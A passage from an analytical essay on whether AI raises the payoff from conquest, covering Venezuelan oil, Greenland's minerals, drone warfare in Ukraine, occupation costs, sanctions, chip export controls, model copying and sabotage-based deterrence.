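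Growth has since stalled. Venezuela told OPEC that it produced 1.224 million barrels a day in October (Espinoza 2026, *Venezuela reportó a la OPEP alza de la producción petrolera*), compared with about 800,000 in January. Exports fell 10 percent in November to their lowest since February (Mendoza 2026, *Venezuela Oil Exports Fall to 9-Month Low*). Producers are waiting for drilling rigs and repairs.

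Brad Setser predicted this in January in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Increasing Venezuela’s Oil Output Will Take Several Years*. He wrote that spending $10 billion to $20 billion to fix existing fields and pipelines could restore about 500,000 barrels a day within a couple of years. Raising output much more would require new fields and perhaps $100 billion over ten years. Venezuelan wells pay back slowly, so oil companies want to know who will govern the country long after the current American president has left office.

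In August the administration announced a deal meant to provide that money. Binkley (2026) reports in *Days after Trump announces Venezuela oil deal* that a new company gets 100-year rights to 17 fields with 65 billion barrels of proven reserves, and the Pentagon gets 35 percent of the company. The United States may buy 20 percent of the output at cost, and a private partner, North American Blue Energy Partners, has promised to invest $100 billion. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls the deal the biggest oil deal in world history.

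The yearly income from the reserves depends on how many wells someone is willing to pay for. If the company someday produced a million barrels a day at a profit of $40 each, and paid no royalties or taxes, the United States would save $2.9 billion a year by buying oil at cost and earn another $4.1 billion from its stake. The total of $7 billion is about 0.02 percent of American GDP. The partners would need eight or nine years at full production to earn back $100 billion, and pumping all 65 billion barrels would take 178 years.

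Private investors could do very well from the same deal even if it is a poor one for the country, just as a ruler can keep the oil money while taxpayers fund the war. Brown, Davis and Rotella (2026) found in *The Secret Terms of Trump's Venezuelan Oil Deal* that a holding company in Barbados keeps some of the investors anonymous, and that a small group, largely chosen by the administration, will have long-term control.

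Venezuela seems to weaken Meierding's argument, because the United States gained control of a lot of oil by force with little fighting or occupation. It did so by leaving most of the old government in place, much as Germany relied on Vichy. The investment obstacle has been harder to overcome and now limits production. None of the accounts of the operation or the deal gives AI as a reason for either, and crude oil supplies very little of the electricity that data centers use.

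### Greenland's unmined ore

In January 2026 President Trump pressed Denmark to give up Greenland and threatened European countries with tariffs. He ruled out force in a speech at Davos on January 21, and dropped the tariff threat hours later, when he announced the outline of an agreement with NATO's secretary general. Many commentators attributed his interest to the island's rare earths, which are used in AI hardware and weapons. Trump had said in December 2025 that he wanted Greenland for national security, not minerals.

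Greenland's minerals would be a poor reason to seize the island. Greenland has about 1.5 million tons of rare earth reserves, according to the US Geological Survey, while the United States has about 1.9 million. No rare earth mine operates in Greenland. A company opening one would need a port, power, housing and roads, since no roads connect Greenland's towns. It would then have to send the ore to a refinery, and most of the world still relies on China for refining.

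Greenland also costs its owner money. Denmark gives Greenland's government a grant of roughly $600 million a year, about half of the island's public budget. All the rare earths mined in the world sell for perhaps $6 billion a year. Even if Greenland captured a tenth of that market, its sales would only about equal the grant, before mining costs. The island's military value could still justify a great deal of spending, but that is separate from the argument about minerals for AI.

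### What the delay costs

The five cases differ mainly in how soon the money arrives and how much someone has to spend first.

| Asset | Income so far | What it needs before it pays more |
|---|---|---|
| Rubaya coltan | About $800,000 a month in taxes, within months | More diggers |
| Venezuelan oil | About $8 billion in sales in four months, much of it owed to Venezuela | $10 billion to $20 billion, then perhaps $100 billion |
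| Minerals and industry in occupied Ukraine | Some grain and coal; no sign of a profit after Russian spending | Rebuilt mines and mills, and an end to the fighting |
| Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant | No electricity sold since September 2022 | Peace, cooling water and secure power lines |
| Greenland's rare earths | None; nobody has seized them | Ports, power, mines and a refinery |

Delay alone can eliminate most of a captured asset's value. Suppose a mine would earn $1 billion a year for ten years, the conqueror discounts future income at 10 percent a year, and there is a 10 percent chance each year of losing the mine permanently. If the mine starts earning in the first year, it is worth about $3.9 billion on the day of capture. If it first needs eight years of construction, it is worth about $0.8 billion, before subtracting the cost of construction. A peaceful owner with no risk of losing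 the mine would value it at about $2.9 billion with the same eight-year delay.

Conquest suits assets that already work and can be run with simple tools, and it suits poor conquerors better than rich ones. If an AI boom pushed up mineral prices for three years, M23 would collect more tax throughout, but the boom could end before a new mine in Greenland shipped any ore.

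## What it costs to take and hold territory, and how other states respond

A gigawatt data center might earn its captor $10 billion in a good year, and Taiwan's fabs might earn more. To collect any of that money, a conqueror has to defeat the host country, control its population, and withstand other states' responses. AI could make each of these easier or harder.

### Taking territory: the evidence from Ukraine

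Autonomous weapons make conquest cheaper only if they help attackers more than defenders. Ukraine is the best place to see which side they help more, because both armies use huge numbers of drones, some of which use AI to stay on target.

Russia has suffered heavy casualties in Ukraine for very little land. Grenada Chronicle's *Russia lost 68,000 soldiers in November to gain 20sq km of Ukraine* (2026), a repost of an Al Jazeera report, gives Ukraine's estimate of 68,104 Russian casualties in November, a record for one month. The Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a Washington think tank, put Russia's net gain that month at less than 20 square kilometers. These figures imply at least 3,400 casualties per square kilometer.

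Both numbers are uncertain. Ukraine has an interest in a high count, and EconoTimes' *Ukraine Estimates Record 68,104 Russian Personnel Losses in November* (2026) notes that Ukraine's bulletins don't give the number of deaths. But h.ua's *Листопад 2026 року став рекордним місяцем втрат російської армії* (2026) reports a similar estimate from Western governments, of nearly 70,000 killed or seriously wounded. For territory, Костенко's *ЗСУ вдалося відвоювати у листопаді 88 км² територій* (2026) reports a count in which Ukraine won back 88 square kilometers and Russia lost ground overall for the fourth month this year.

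In purely economic terms, Russia loses far more from this exchange than it gains. Suppose a third of November's casualties never work again, and each would have produced $30,000 a year, about the Russian average. Russia then loses $680 million of output a year for as long as they would have worked. Before the war, Ukraine produced about $340,000 a year per square kilometer, so 20 square kilometers would bring Russia about $7 million a year even if it could take everything produced there. Even if Ukraine exaggerated the casualties threefold, the loss would be more than 30 times the gain. But Russia is fighting for political aims, and it may hope that the Ukrainian army eventually breaks, which would bring far more land with few additional losses.

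Russia still relies mostly on soldiers to take and hold ground in Ukraine, although machines do much of the killing. *Putin’s Army Gained Just EIGHT Square Miles in November* (Smart and Pfarrer, 2026) cites an estimate that Russia signs up about 29,000 recruits a month, so replacing November's casualties would take more than two months. *Total russian combat losses in Ukraine as of November 25, 2026* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026) counts about 1.64 million Russian personnel, 620,000 drones and 3,220 ground robots lost since the invasion, or roughly 510 people for every ground robot.

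Drones help the defender, because an attacker has to cross open ground where a drone costing about $500 can destroy a vehicle worth hundreds of thousands. An attacker can still advance if the other side is short of troops. Ukraine took back an estimated 214 square kilometers in November against an army with plenty of drones, and ISW had already concluded at the start of the month that Russia had lost the initiative across the front as a whole, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russian forces lose initiative across most front sectors amid record October losses* (2026).

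Long-range strikes have a different balance of costs, which depends on the interceptors the defender has in stock. Russia sent about 1,960 drones at Ukrainian cities in one week around the end of November, according to President Volodymyr Zelenskyy, and Ukraine says it stops 83 percent of drones. At that rate, about 330 got through. At a commonly quoted price of $35,000 each, the week's drones cost $69 million. If Ukraine used two $3,000 interceptor drones to stop each of the others, its defense cost about $10 million. If it used one $4 million Patriot missile for each, the defense cost $6.5 billion. The defender can therefore spend about a seventh as much as the attacker or nearly a hundred times as much. But these strikes can only destroy, so an army can't use them to capture a working factory.

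### Why better AI may not bring victory

*The More Dismal Science* (Lindsay 2024) argues that more chips, data and engineers do not automatically give a country more military power. Gunpowder and aircraft required new doctrines and new arms industries, which not every country managed to build, and those that did still lost some of their wars. AI makes prediction easier, which makes good data and good judgment more valuable, and an army depends on its people and institutions for both. An army also has to operate against an opponent who is trying to confuse it, without the contracts and courts that companies have.

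AI has improved a lot since 2024 and now makes many decisions that once needed a person, so the point about judgment may weaken over time. The point about institutions depends less on how capable the software is. The United States had far better technology than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, but did not win any of those wars decisively.

Cheaper weapons could also cause more wars without making conquest more profitable. Lindsay explains this with a standard model in which two states can either bargain over territory or fight for it. Suppose the territory is worth 100, both sides think the attacker has a 60 percent chance of winning all of it, and a war would cause each side losses worth 15. The attacker expects 45 from fighting, so it will accept any deal worth at least that much. The defender expects 25 from fighting, so it will give up as much as 75 to avoid war. Any deal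 that gives the attacker between 45 and 75 leaves both sides better off than war.

If autonomous weapons cut the cost of war to 5 for each side, the range of possible deals shrinks to between 55 and 65. If the attacker then wrongly thinks its chance of winning is 75 percent, it insists on at least 70, which is more than the defender will give, so they fight. When war cost more, the attacker would still have accepted 60 despite the same mistake, and the two could have agreed. AI makes such mistakes easier to make, because neither side can prove how strong it is without revealing how its best software works, which would help its opponent to counter it.

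### Holding territory: how many soldiers an occupier needs

Planners often estimate the force needed to hold territory by starting from the number of soldiers and police per 1,000 residents. In 1995, James Quinlivan, an analyst at RAND, compared past operations and found that difficult ones, such as Britain's in Malaya and Northern Ireland, used about 20 per 1,000. The American constabulary in Germany after World War II had about 2. The US Army's 2006 counterinsurgency manual recommended 20 to 25.

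These ratios are rules of thumb. The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman studied 171 counterinsurgency campaigns since World War I and found no threshold above which an occupier could expect to succeed. Still, the ratios suggest that an occupier of ten million people might manage with 20,000 troops if the population has accepted defeat, as most Germans had in 1945, but should expect to need 200,000 if many people resist.

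AI can replace people who do surveillance more easily than people who search houses and make arrests. The largest test is Xinjiang, a Chinese region of about 25 million people, many of them Uyghurs. Human Rights Watch has documented a system that police there use to flag people for investigation by combining camera footage, checkpoint records and phone searches. At first the authorities needed more police to run it. The researchers Adrian Zenz and James Leibold counted more than 90,000 advertised police and security jobs in about a year, and the region's security spending nearly doubled in 2017, to around $350 per resident. The authorities also detained perhaps a million people. When Associated Press reporters visited in 2021, many of the checkpoints and armored vehicles were gone, but the cameras remained and people were still afraid.

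Surveillance may eventually let a government reduce its patrols, but in Xinjiang this came after years of heavier policing and mass detention. A foreign occupier would start from a worse position than China, which already governed the region and held its residents' records. A defeated government may have moved its records abroad.

Other evidence from China is more favorable to the occupier. The economist Martin Beraja and three coauthors found that local governments bought more facial recognition after protests, and that places with more of this technology later had less unrest under conditions that usually lead to it. But these findings don't show how many soldiers an occupier could withdraw.

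An occupier that cuts its garrison because its surveillance and weapons systems work on ordinary days risks a failure like Israel's in October 2023. Israel had spent about $1.1 billion on a barrier around Gaza with cameras, sensors and remotely operated guns. Hamas disabled much of the equipment, partly with small drones, broke through in dozens of places and killed about 1,200 people.

### What occupying ten million people might cost

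In the example below, each soldier or police officer costs the occupier $100,000 a year, including equipment and lost civilian output. The savings are guesses, and no occupation has yet achieved the larger one.

| Case | Soldiers and police | Their yearly cost | Surveillance and repairs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No savings from AI | 200,000 | $20 billion | none | $20 billion |
| AI replaces a quarter of them | 150,000 | $15 billion | $2 billion | $17 billion |
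| AI replaces 60 percent | 80,000 | $8 billion | $3 billion | $11 billion |
| The same, but saboteurs adapt | 120,000 | $12 billion | $5 billion | $17 billion |

The savings from surveillance would matter mainly in fairly poor countries, which have few fabs or data centers. Suppose the occupier can take 30 percent of peacetime output before paying for control. Without AI, it covers its costs only if the country produces more than about $6,700 per person. The largest saving lowers that threshold to about $3,700. A country that produces $30,000 per person would yield $90 billion, enough to pay for even the full garrison, and the occupier could lose more from a fall in production than from the cost of policing.

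The result changes if the occupier's army is very expensive. American officials put the cost of each soldier in Afghanistan at about $1 million a year. At that price, 200,000 soldiers would cost $200 billion, and occupying the same rich country would lose $110 billion a year. The largest saving from automated policing would cut the total cost to $83 billion and leave a profit of $7 billion, so rich countries with costly armies have the most to gain from it.

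Residents would also have AI, which they could use to translate an occupier's messages, fly cheap drones or break into badly protected computers. A few saboteurs can force an occupier to guard thousands of places. Liberman was right that occupiers can use modern technology for surveillance, but when he wrote, their opponents had much less of that technology.

Replacing soldiers with machines may also change whom the resistance attacks. Lindsay cites evidence from Pakistan that militants subjected to drone strikes carried out more terrorist attacks on civilians. He also argues that a state using machines may look unwilling to take casualties, which gives its opponents a reason to find ways to inflict them. In an occupied country, the likely victims would be administrators, engineers and local people who cooperate.

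### Guarding a site instead of a country

A conqueror could save most of this money by holding only the valuable site. If 1,000 guards are enough to protect a gigawatt data center, they cost $100 million a year, about 1 percent of what the site earns in the good case. If the site also depends on 200 kilometers of power lines and water pipes, and guarding them takes 10 people per kilometer across all shifts, the conqueror needs another 2,000 guards. The total is then $300 million a year, still only about 3 percent of those earnings.

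The guards can't stop every attack, and each week without power would cost the site about $190 million. Russian troops hold the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant securely, for example, but that hasn't protected its power lines. The site would also need spare parts, and its staff would need food, housing and a safe road to work.

A fence keeps out thieves and perhaps saboteurs, but it won't stop the invaded country's army, which may be just outside. Holding a small site is cheap only if the conqueror has already beaten that army or frightened it into leaving the site alone. The estimate then has to include the cost of taking the country, even if the conqueror wants only the site.

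### Nuclear weapons, sanctions and lost trade

A small risk of nuclear war can outweigh a very profitable conquest. In the best case, with everyone's cooperation, Taiwan's fabs might earn $87 billion a year, or $870 billion over ten years if the income somehow held up. If a nuclear war would cost the conqueror $100 trillion, about five years of China's output, without counting the deaths, a 0.9 percent chance of causing one would cancel the entire gain.

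About 40 countries have nuclear weapons or a formal alliance with a state that does, but Ukraine and Taiwan have neither. Nuclear weapons can also protect a conqueror from other states. Fazal (2022) notes in *The Return of Conquest?* that an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait, but no coalition has fought to expel Russia from Ukraine, partly because of Russia's nuclear arsenal.

AI might weaken this deterrent. Rendall and colleagues report that some analysts fear it could find hidden submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make missile defense nearly perfect. The political scientist James Fearon replies that states could adopt countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. A conqueror would also need to be nearly certain of destroying every warhead, because an attack that destroyed 99 percent of 300 warheads would leave three. But even if AI never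 made such an attack possible, a state that thinks it is about to lose its weapons may fire them early.

Sanctions are a weaker threat, but governments can use them against a nuclear power. Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves in 2022. If those reserves could have earned 4 percent a year, the freeze costs Russia $12 billion annually, and confiscation would cost it the whole sum. Russia also lost most of its gas sales to Europe. Yet its economy shrank only slightly in 2022 and grew by around 4 percent in each of the next two years, partly because China and India bought its oil and partly because it produced more for the war. Shells and tanks add to GDP without making Russians better off, so growth understates the damage, but sanctions clearly did not make the war unaffordable.

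China depends much more on trade with the countries that would impose sanctions. Bloomberg Economics estimated in January 2024 that a war over Taiwan would cut China's output by almost 17 percent in the first year, counting lost chips and shipping as well as sanctions. On an economy of $20 trillion, that is about $3.4 trillion, nearly 40 times the best-case income from the fabs. The estimate comes from modeling a war that has never happened, but even if it were ten times too high, the loss would be nearly four times the best-case income, which an occupier under sanctions wouldn't get.

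In the same estimate, American output falls by almost 7 percent. A conqueror may therefore doubt that other countries would keep up the strongest sanctions for long, or that all of them would join in.

### The record of conquest since 1945

States have continued to conquer territory since 1945, but in smaller pieces. Altman (2020), in *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945*, found that attempts to seize whole states became rare, while attempts to seize parts of them remained far more common than earlier studies had recognized. Before 1945, states often started a war and then occupied a large area. Since then, they have more often seized a small area first and tried to avoid a war over it, a strategy called the fait accompli. They tend to pick places with few residents and no garrison.

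The number of attempted conquests depends on what counts as one. Altman's new book, *Taking Territory*, covers 175 attempts between 1918 and 2024, or about 1.6 a year, according to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026). The Economist excluded small islands and unpopulated areas from his data and found that violent bids for territory fell from roughly one a year to almost none. States still take territory, but they have mostly stopped attacking places where many people live.

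This pattern is fairly reassuring for the owners of fabs and data centers, because these facilities need staff, roads and power and are usually near cities. A mineral deposit in an empty border region, or under the sea around a disputed island, is much more like the places states seize.

Profit doesn't seem to explain most of these seizures. Altman and Lee (2022) argue in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate* that the material or ethnic value of territory does little to explain why disputes have escalated since 1945. In their account, states more often seize land to be seen doing so, and many attempts come from officers who hope to advance their careers. If so, making some sites more valuable may have little effect on how often states seize land. But the evidence comes from decades in which the most valuable places were hard to exploit or well defended, so it can't show what governments would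 do if conquering them became very profitable.

The decline in the conquest of whole states is easier to see. According to Fazal, a state disappeared every three years on average from 1816 to 1945, or about 43 in all. There were about a third as many states then as now, so the same risk per country today would mean losing roughly one a year. About half of the states that have died violently since 1816 later returned, often because nationalists kept resisting. A conqueror estimating its gains over many decades should allow for the chance of losing them.

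### Why conquest declined, and whether the norm is weakening

Fazal gives most of the credit for the decline to the norm against conquest, but Altman finds that most of the evidence for the norm's effect "withers under investigation with new data", and that states are more reluctant to risk war than to change borders. If fear of war is the main restraint, AI weapons that make war quicker and easier could remove it, but if the norm is, the reaction of other states matters more than how hard it is to fight.

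Other states now react less strongly to conquest. Fazal's *Conquests Are Back* (2025, reproduced in full in Vandenbroeck's *Ukraine Today*) calls the norm against conquest a crumbling pillar of the international order. Many countries kept normal relations with Russia after 2022, and Azerbaijan's takeover of Nagorno-Karabakh in 2023 drew little response. Fazal expects small seizures to do the most damage, because each is too minor for other states to punish and together they make conquest look normal. Votes at the United Nations also suggest that support for the norm has weakened. In March 2022, 141 countries voted to condemn Russia's invasion and 5 voted against. In February 2025, a resolution supporting Ukraine passed by only 93 to 18, and the United States voted against it. The texts differed, so not all of the drop reflects weaker support for the norm.

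The Carnegie Endowment (2025) is more optimistic and calls the norm highly resilient, because most states still accept the borders they have had since World War II. Conquerors also still make excuses. Vladimir Putin said Ukraine wasn't a real state, and Rwanda denies any part in M23's conquests. Fazal treats such excuses as evidence that the norm survives, since a government that rejected it altogether wouldn't bother with them. That is reasonable, but excuses are easy to make, so they are weaker evidence of what governments are willing to do than of what they are willing to admit.

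### Who would enforce it if conquest paid

Small states have the strongest interest in the norm against conquest but the least power to enforce it. Days before Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, Kenya's ambassador to the United Nations, Martin Kimani, told the Security Council that, for the sake of peace, African countries had accepted borders they didn't like. Countries near Russia have an equally direct interest, and some have sent Ukraine a great deal of help.

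The United States has been the main enforcer of the ban on annexation. In Vanderbilt Law School's *The Prohibition of Annexations is Foundational to the World Order*, the law professors Ingrid Brunk and Monica Hakimi argue that American security commitments upheld the ban, and that President Trump's threats toward Canada, Denmark and the Palestinians now put those commitments at risk. IAI, an Italian research institute, adds that his administration has started two wars against Iran and pursued regime change by force in Venezuela and Cuba. None of these is strictly a conquest, but a government that uses force so freely will have trouble persuading others to punish another state for using it.

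China might take over some of the enforcement of the rule against taking territory. Fazal imagines it first absorbing Taiwan and settling its claims at sea, then punishing other states that take territory, because disorder would hurt its trade. The United States similarly began to champion fixed borders after it had finished expanding across North America. Enforcement on those terms would protect some of China's neighbors, but not Taiwan.

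AI could make a powerful state better off abandoning the norm against conquest. Suppose peaceful borders are worth 10 a year to the state, mainly through trade, and enforcing the norm costs it 4, leaving a net gain of 6. If its own conquests would bring in 3 after all costs, it will keep enforcing the norm. If AI raises that to 8, it does better by abandoning the norm, even if other states then start conquering too and it loses the whole 10. It would gain most by conquering while every other state obeyed the norm, which would bring in up to 18 before the cost of enforcement.

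Not every government would reason like this. Fazal lists several motives for obeying the norm against conquest: some states have no territorial ambitions, others find conquest unthinkable, value stability or fear punishment. Higher profits from conquest could create new ambitions and make stability look less valuable. They would have less effect on a government that finds conquest unthinkable, at least until a new leader came to power. Fear of punishment would last only as long as enough states were willing to punish conquest.

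Fazal also says the norm against conquest took hold partly because trade gave countries access to resources without conquest. The norm would therefore probably weaken if conquest became more profitable. An analyst who raises the estimated profit from conquest should also lower the estimated punishment, at least when the conqueror is one of the states that used to enforce the norm.

Some of the most likely victims could punish a conqueror by withholding exports. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan are much weaker than the United States or China, but they make machines, materials and chips that an AI economy can't easily replace. If they jointly stopped supplying an aggressor, they could do more damage than most countries of their size could with their armies. They would lose sales, though, and each would be tempted to let the others bear the cost.

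## Whether buying, building, copying or destroying works better

A profitable conquest can still be the wrong choice if the conqueror could have got the same thing for less. Suppose a country values a certain amount of computing at $100 billion a year and could get it by conquest for $80 billion a year, counting every cost, leaving a profit of $20 billion a year. If it could rent the same computing for $50 billion a year, its profit would be $50 billion a year, so going to war would leave it $30 billion a year worse off than renting.

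### Buying from a seller who can refuse

As Rosecrance argued, states have little need to own what they can reliably buy. A buyer that takes over its supplier can save at most the supplier's profit on what it buys. At TSMC's operating margin of 58.7 percent, a country that buys $20 billion of chips a year pays about $12 billion more than they cost to make. If it conquered the fabs and ran them perfectly, it would save only that much on its own purchases. Renting is also cheap compared with war. Bloomberg Economics estimated that a war over Taiwan would cost China about $3.4 trillion in its first year. That money would rent about 140 one-gigawatt data centers with new chips, if that many were available.

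Buying looks worse when the seller might stop selling. Suppose a country spends $50 billion a year on imported chips and would lose $500 billion in a year without them. A 2 percent yearly chance of a cutoff costs it an average of $10 billion a year, but a 30 percent chance costs it $150 billion, three times what it spends on chips. Stockpiling a year's supply would cost $17.5 billion a year if chips lose 30 percent of their value annually and borrowing costs 5 percent. A government that expects a cutoff should therefore consider stockpiling well before invading, though the seller can also limit sales to prevent stockpiling.

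Monteiro and Debs's *An Economic Theory of War* (2018) explains why a country in this position might fight a stronger one. A state that dominates the world economy can squeeze a weaker state through tariffs, sanctions or embargoes, and it can't make a binding promise not to. The weaker state expects to lose part of whatever it produces, so it invests less. Both states could be richer if the weaker one invested fully, but the stronger one fears that this growth will turn into military power. If peace wastes more output than a war would cost, no peaceful deal satisfies both sides.

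In an invented example, the weaker state invests *I* and produces 20√*I*. If it could keep everything, it would invest 100 and produce 200, for a net gain of 100. In the model, however, the share of extra output it can keep equals its chance of winning a war. With a 40 percent chance, it invests only 16 and produces 80, which leaves 64 for the two states to divide, 36 less than the possible 100. If a war would cost the two sides a total of 25, they fight, because that is less than the 36 lost under peace. With a 60 percent chance, the weaker state would invest 36 and peace would waste only 16, which is less than the cost of war, so the two could reach a deal.

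Monteiro and Debs argue that weakness can make war more attractive, because a weak state gets such bad terms in peace. Many scholars instead expect a rising country to wait to fight until it is stronger.

Their main case is the Second World War. Japan's economy was 23 percent the size of America's in 1940, up from 15 percent in 1929, and it ran largely on American oil. On July 24, 1941, Japan began an advance into Southeast Asia to get resources of its own. The United States stopped all oil sales to Japan the next day. Japan's leaders saw a choice between economic decline and war with a far larger economy, and in December they attacked Pearl Harbor. Germany's economy was 43 percent the size of America's in 1938. It had depended on American loans in the 1920s and nearly collapsed when they stopped. Hitler became convinced that the United States would use its economic position to hold Germany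 back, and he declared war on it four days after Pearl Harbor.

The theory fits Japan better than Germany, since no American trade policy would have satisfied Hitler's plans for Eastern Europe. But the oil embargo on Japan widened a war of conquest that Japan had already been fighting in China for four years. Monteiro and Debs themselves say that economic motives were only one of several causes.

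### Chip controls as a cause of war

American limits on chip exports give China some of the same reasons for worry, and the terms changed repeatedly in 2026. Until January, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses these exports, presumed that it would refuse sales to China of Nvidia's H200 and less advanced chips. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS began judging each sale separately. In May, it issued guidance that exporters also need a license to sell advanced chips to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, as Quartz (2026) reported.

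A BIS rule in force since November 19 restricts renting as well. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires a license for advanced chips in data centers anywhere that provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. It also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around the limits on shipping chips.

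China's leaders could find January's relaxation nearly as worrying as November's restriction. Both show that the supply depends on decisions in Washington that can change within months, and no American president can bind the next one.

In 2018, Monteiro and Debs were fairly optimistic about peace between the United States and China because nuclear weapons made war extremely destructive and China's membership in the World Trade Organization (WTO) made it expensive for the United States to single China out. Nuclear weapons still have that effect, but the WTO now offers much less protection. Its appeals body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019, and the United States maintains that the WTO can't review measures taken for national security.

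Chips are still a weaker reason for war than oil was in 1941. A navy without fuel has to stay in port, while a data center without new chips keeps running but falls behind newer ones. Japan could also hope to replace American oil by conquering the Dutch East Indies, but conquering Taiwan wouldn't give China the technology it lacks, because TSMC's fabs need machines and parts from the United States and its allies. A victory would probably tighten the restrictions. China can also retaliate without fighting, as it did when it banned gallium exports, and this gives the United States a reason to limit the restrictions.

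Export controls also push China to build its own supply. When Chinese companies can't buy or rent Nvidia's chips, they have to buy from Chinese chipmakers, which can spend the revenue on better products. As that supply grows, American threats to withhold chips become less effective. Monteiro and Debs describe a similar effect in the late nineteenth century, when the rising United States already had its own sphere of influence in the Americas and so had little economic reason to fight Britain.

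This counterargument is stronger over ten years than over two. China still makes few AI chips, so for now the controls leave it short of computing power. The Chinese government wanted an independent chip industry long before the controls, so they sped up an existing policy. If chip controls make war more likely, the danger is greatest before Chinese factories catch up.

### Building: outgrowing rivals without taking land

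Growth at home can bring in more than conquest. In an economy of $20 trillion, about the size of China's, one extra percentage point of growth adds $200 billion to yearly output. That is more than twice what Taiwan's fabs might earn for an occupier even if everyone cooperated.

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines an extreme version of this, in which the leading AI country ends up producing more than 99 percent of the world's output without attacking anyone. The argument assumes that AI and robots can do both mental and physical work. A country can then use its output to make more workers, who produce more output, so its growth rate rises as it gets bigger. Forethought illustrates this with the equation

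*Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)*

where *Y₀* is a country's output at the start, *t* is the time in years and *k* sets how strongly size increases growth. With *k* at 0.001, a country with an output of 30 starts by growing 3 percent a year and a country with 20 starts at 2 percent.

| Year | Larger country | Smaller country | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 20 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 75 | 33 | 2.25 |
| 30 | 300 | 50 | 6 |
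| 33 | 3,000 | 59 | 51 |

The equation gives the larger country infinite output soon after year 33, so it can apply only until something else limits growth. Forethought also notes that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth very much.

Trade among other countries makes it harder for one country to outgrow them, because they then grow like a single large economy. The country can outgrow them only if it starts with more than half of world output. The United States has about a quarter. Forethought thinks a lead in AI could raise this to around 70 percent, based on how far Britain pulled ahead during the Industrial Revolution. An eightfold rise in American output relative to everyone else's would be enough, since 8 × 25 is 200, compared with 75 for the rest of the world. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

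The leading country would also have to give up goods it can't make. If the United States stopped trading suddenly, it would have to reproduce ASML's work before it could make more advanced chips. Forethought supposes that output might fall to a third everywhere, which would leave the American share of world output unchanged. A gradual separation would cost less. When an economy doubles every year, a government might accept a temporary loss in return for permanent dominance.

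The objection Forethought takes most seriously is that other countries can copy what the leader invents. If the United States led, its own AI companies would help them by competing to sell services to, say, German manufacturers, because most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. German factories might then produce the first advanced robots and use them to build the next generation. To prevent this, the American government would have to block sales that make Americans richer. Forethought concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest, but only with a large, coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading. It thinks the most likely case is a group of democracies that extends its chip controls to outgrow authoritarian states.

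RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) also reaches a divided result, after simulating competition between a leader and a follower under a wide range of assumptions. In some runs, technology spreads and the follower catches up. In others, the leader earns more from AI, spends the money on more computing and collects more data from its users, until a modest early lead becomes overwhelming. This can happen even without AI that improves itself. The simulations also suggest that the follower gains much more by acting while the gap is small than by trying to stop the leader later.

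A country that could outgrow all others would have little economic reason to conquer them. But its success would give them a reason to attack it, a possibility Forethought explicitly leaves out.

### Copying: what territory adds to knowledge

A state can get a rival's AI without invading. It can steal the weights by hacking the developer or recruiting an employee. It can buy access to the model, collect many of its answers and train its own model to imitate them. It can also download open-weight models, the best of which are only some months behind the leading closed models in late 2026.

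Developers give away useful information even when they keep the weights secret. Forethought argues that OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from 2024, became much easier for rivals to reproduce after OpenAI published a graph of how its performance improved with more computing time. The Chinese company DeepSeek then developed its R1 model by copying and improving American training methods.

Copying is also faster than war. If a rival is six months ahead and a conquest takes a year to plan, fight and consolidate, the conqueror will capture a model it could already have matched.

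Seizing territory gives a state things that a copied model file doesn't contain, such as chips, electricity, ore and the practical experience of people who run a fab. A state can take apart a captured or purchased chip and still be unable to make one like it. A conqueror can also deprive the original owner of an asset, whereas a copied model keeps working for both sides.

Easy copying can make physical assets more attractive. China has about a fifth of America's AI computing capacity, so it could run only about a fifth as many copies of a stolen American model, and its shortage of chips would matter more than before the theft. That is a reason to buy or build chips, and perhaps to smuggle them, but a poor reason to invade, since most of the world's best data centers are in the United States, which has nuclear weapons.

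Copying may also become harder. A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of Forethought's article, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, predicts that leaks and spying will drop sharply once AI systems do the research, because no human employees will know the important secrets. They think even a small country with a long enough head start could then outgrow everyone, unless others attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo. If that is right, rivals would be unable to copy the leader just when its advantage mattered most, and would have fewer peaceful ways to catch up.

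### Destroying: deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang propose that states use the threat of sabotage to restrain one another. If one state made an aggressive bid to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would disable the project, first with covert cyberattacks and, if necessary, by bombing data centers. Each state would expect this and hold back. The three call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after nuclear mutual assured destruction, and argue that the major powers are already in this position.

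This kind of deterrence works only if a rival notices the project, believes it is dangerous, and is able and willing to disable it, and if the state running the project backs down when threatened. If each of these four conditions independently had a 70 percent chance of being met, deterrence would work about 24 percent of the time.

IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* expects China to find out what American AI companies are doing, because the companies probably can't keep its spies out. It is less certain that China will see the danger. Influential people in China are more likely than those in the United States to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence, and a government that doesn't believe in the danger won't threaten war to prevent it, however good its spying is.

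Sabotage may also achieve less than its supporters hope. If a country doubles its computing capacity every year, destroying half of it sets the country back only one year. The model weights would survive in copies elsewhere, and the victim would hide and protect its projects better after the attack. To cause a lasting delay, an attacker would have to strike repeatedly or hit the chip factories, and either would look much more like war.

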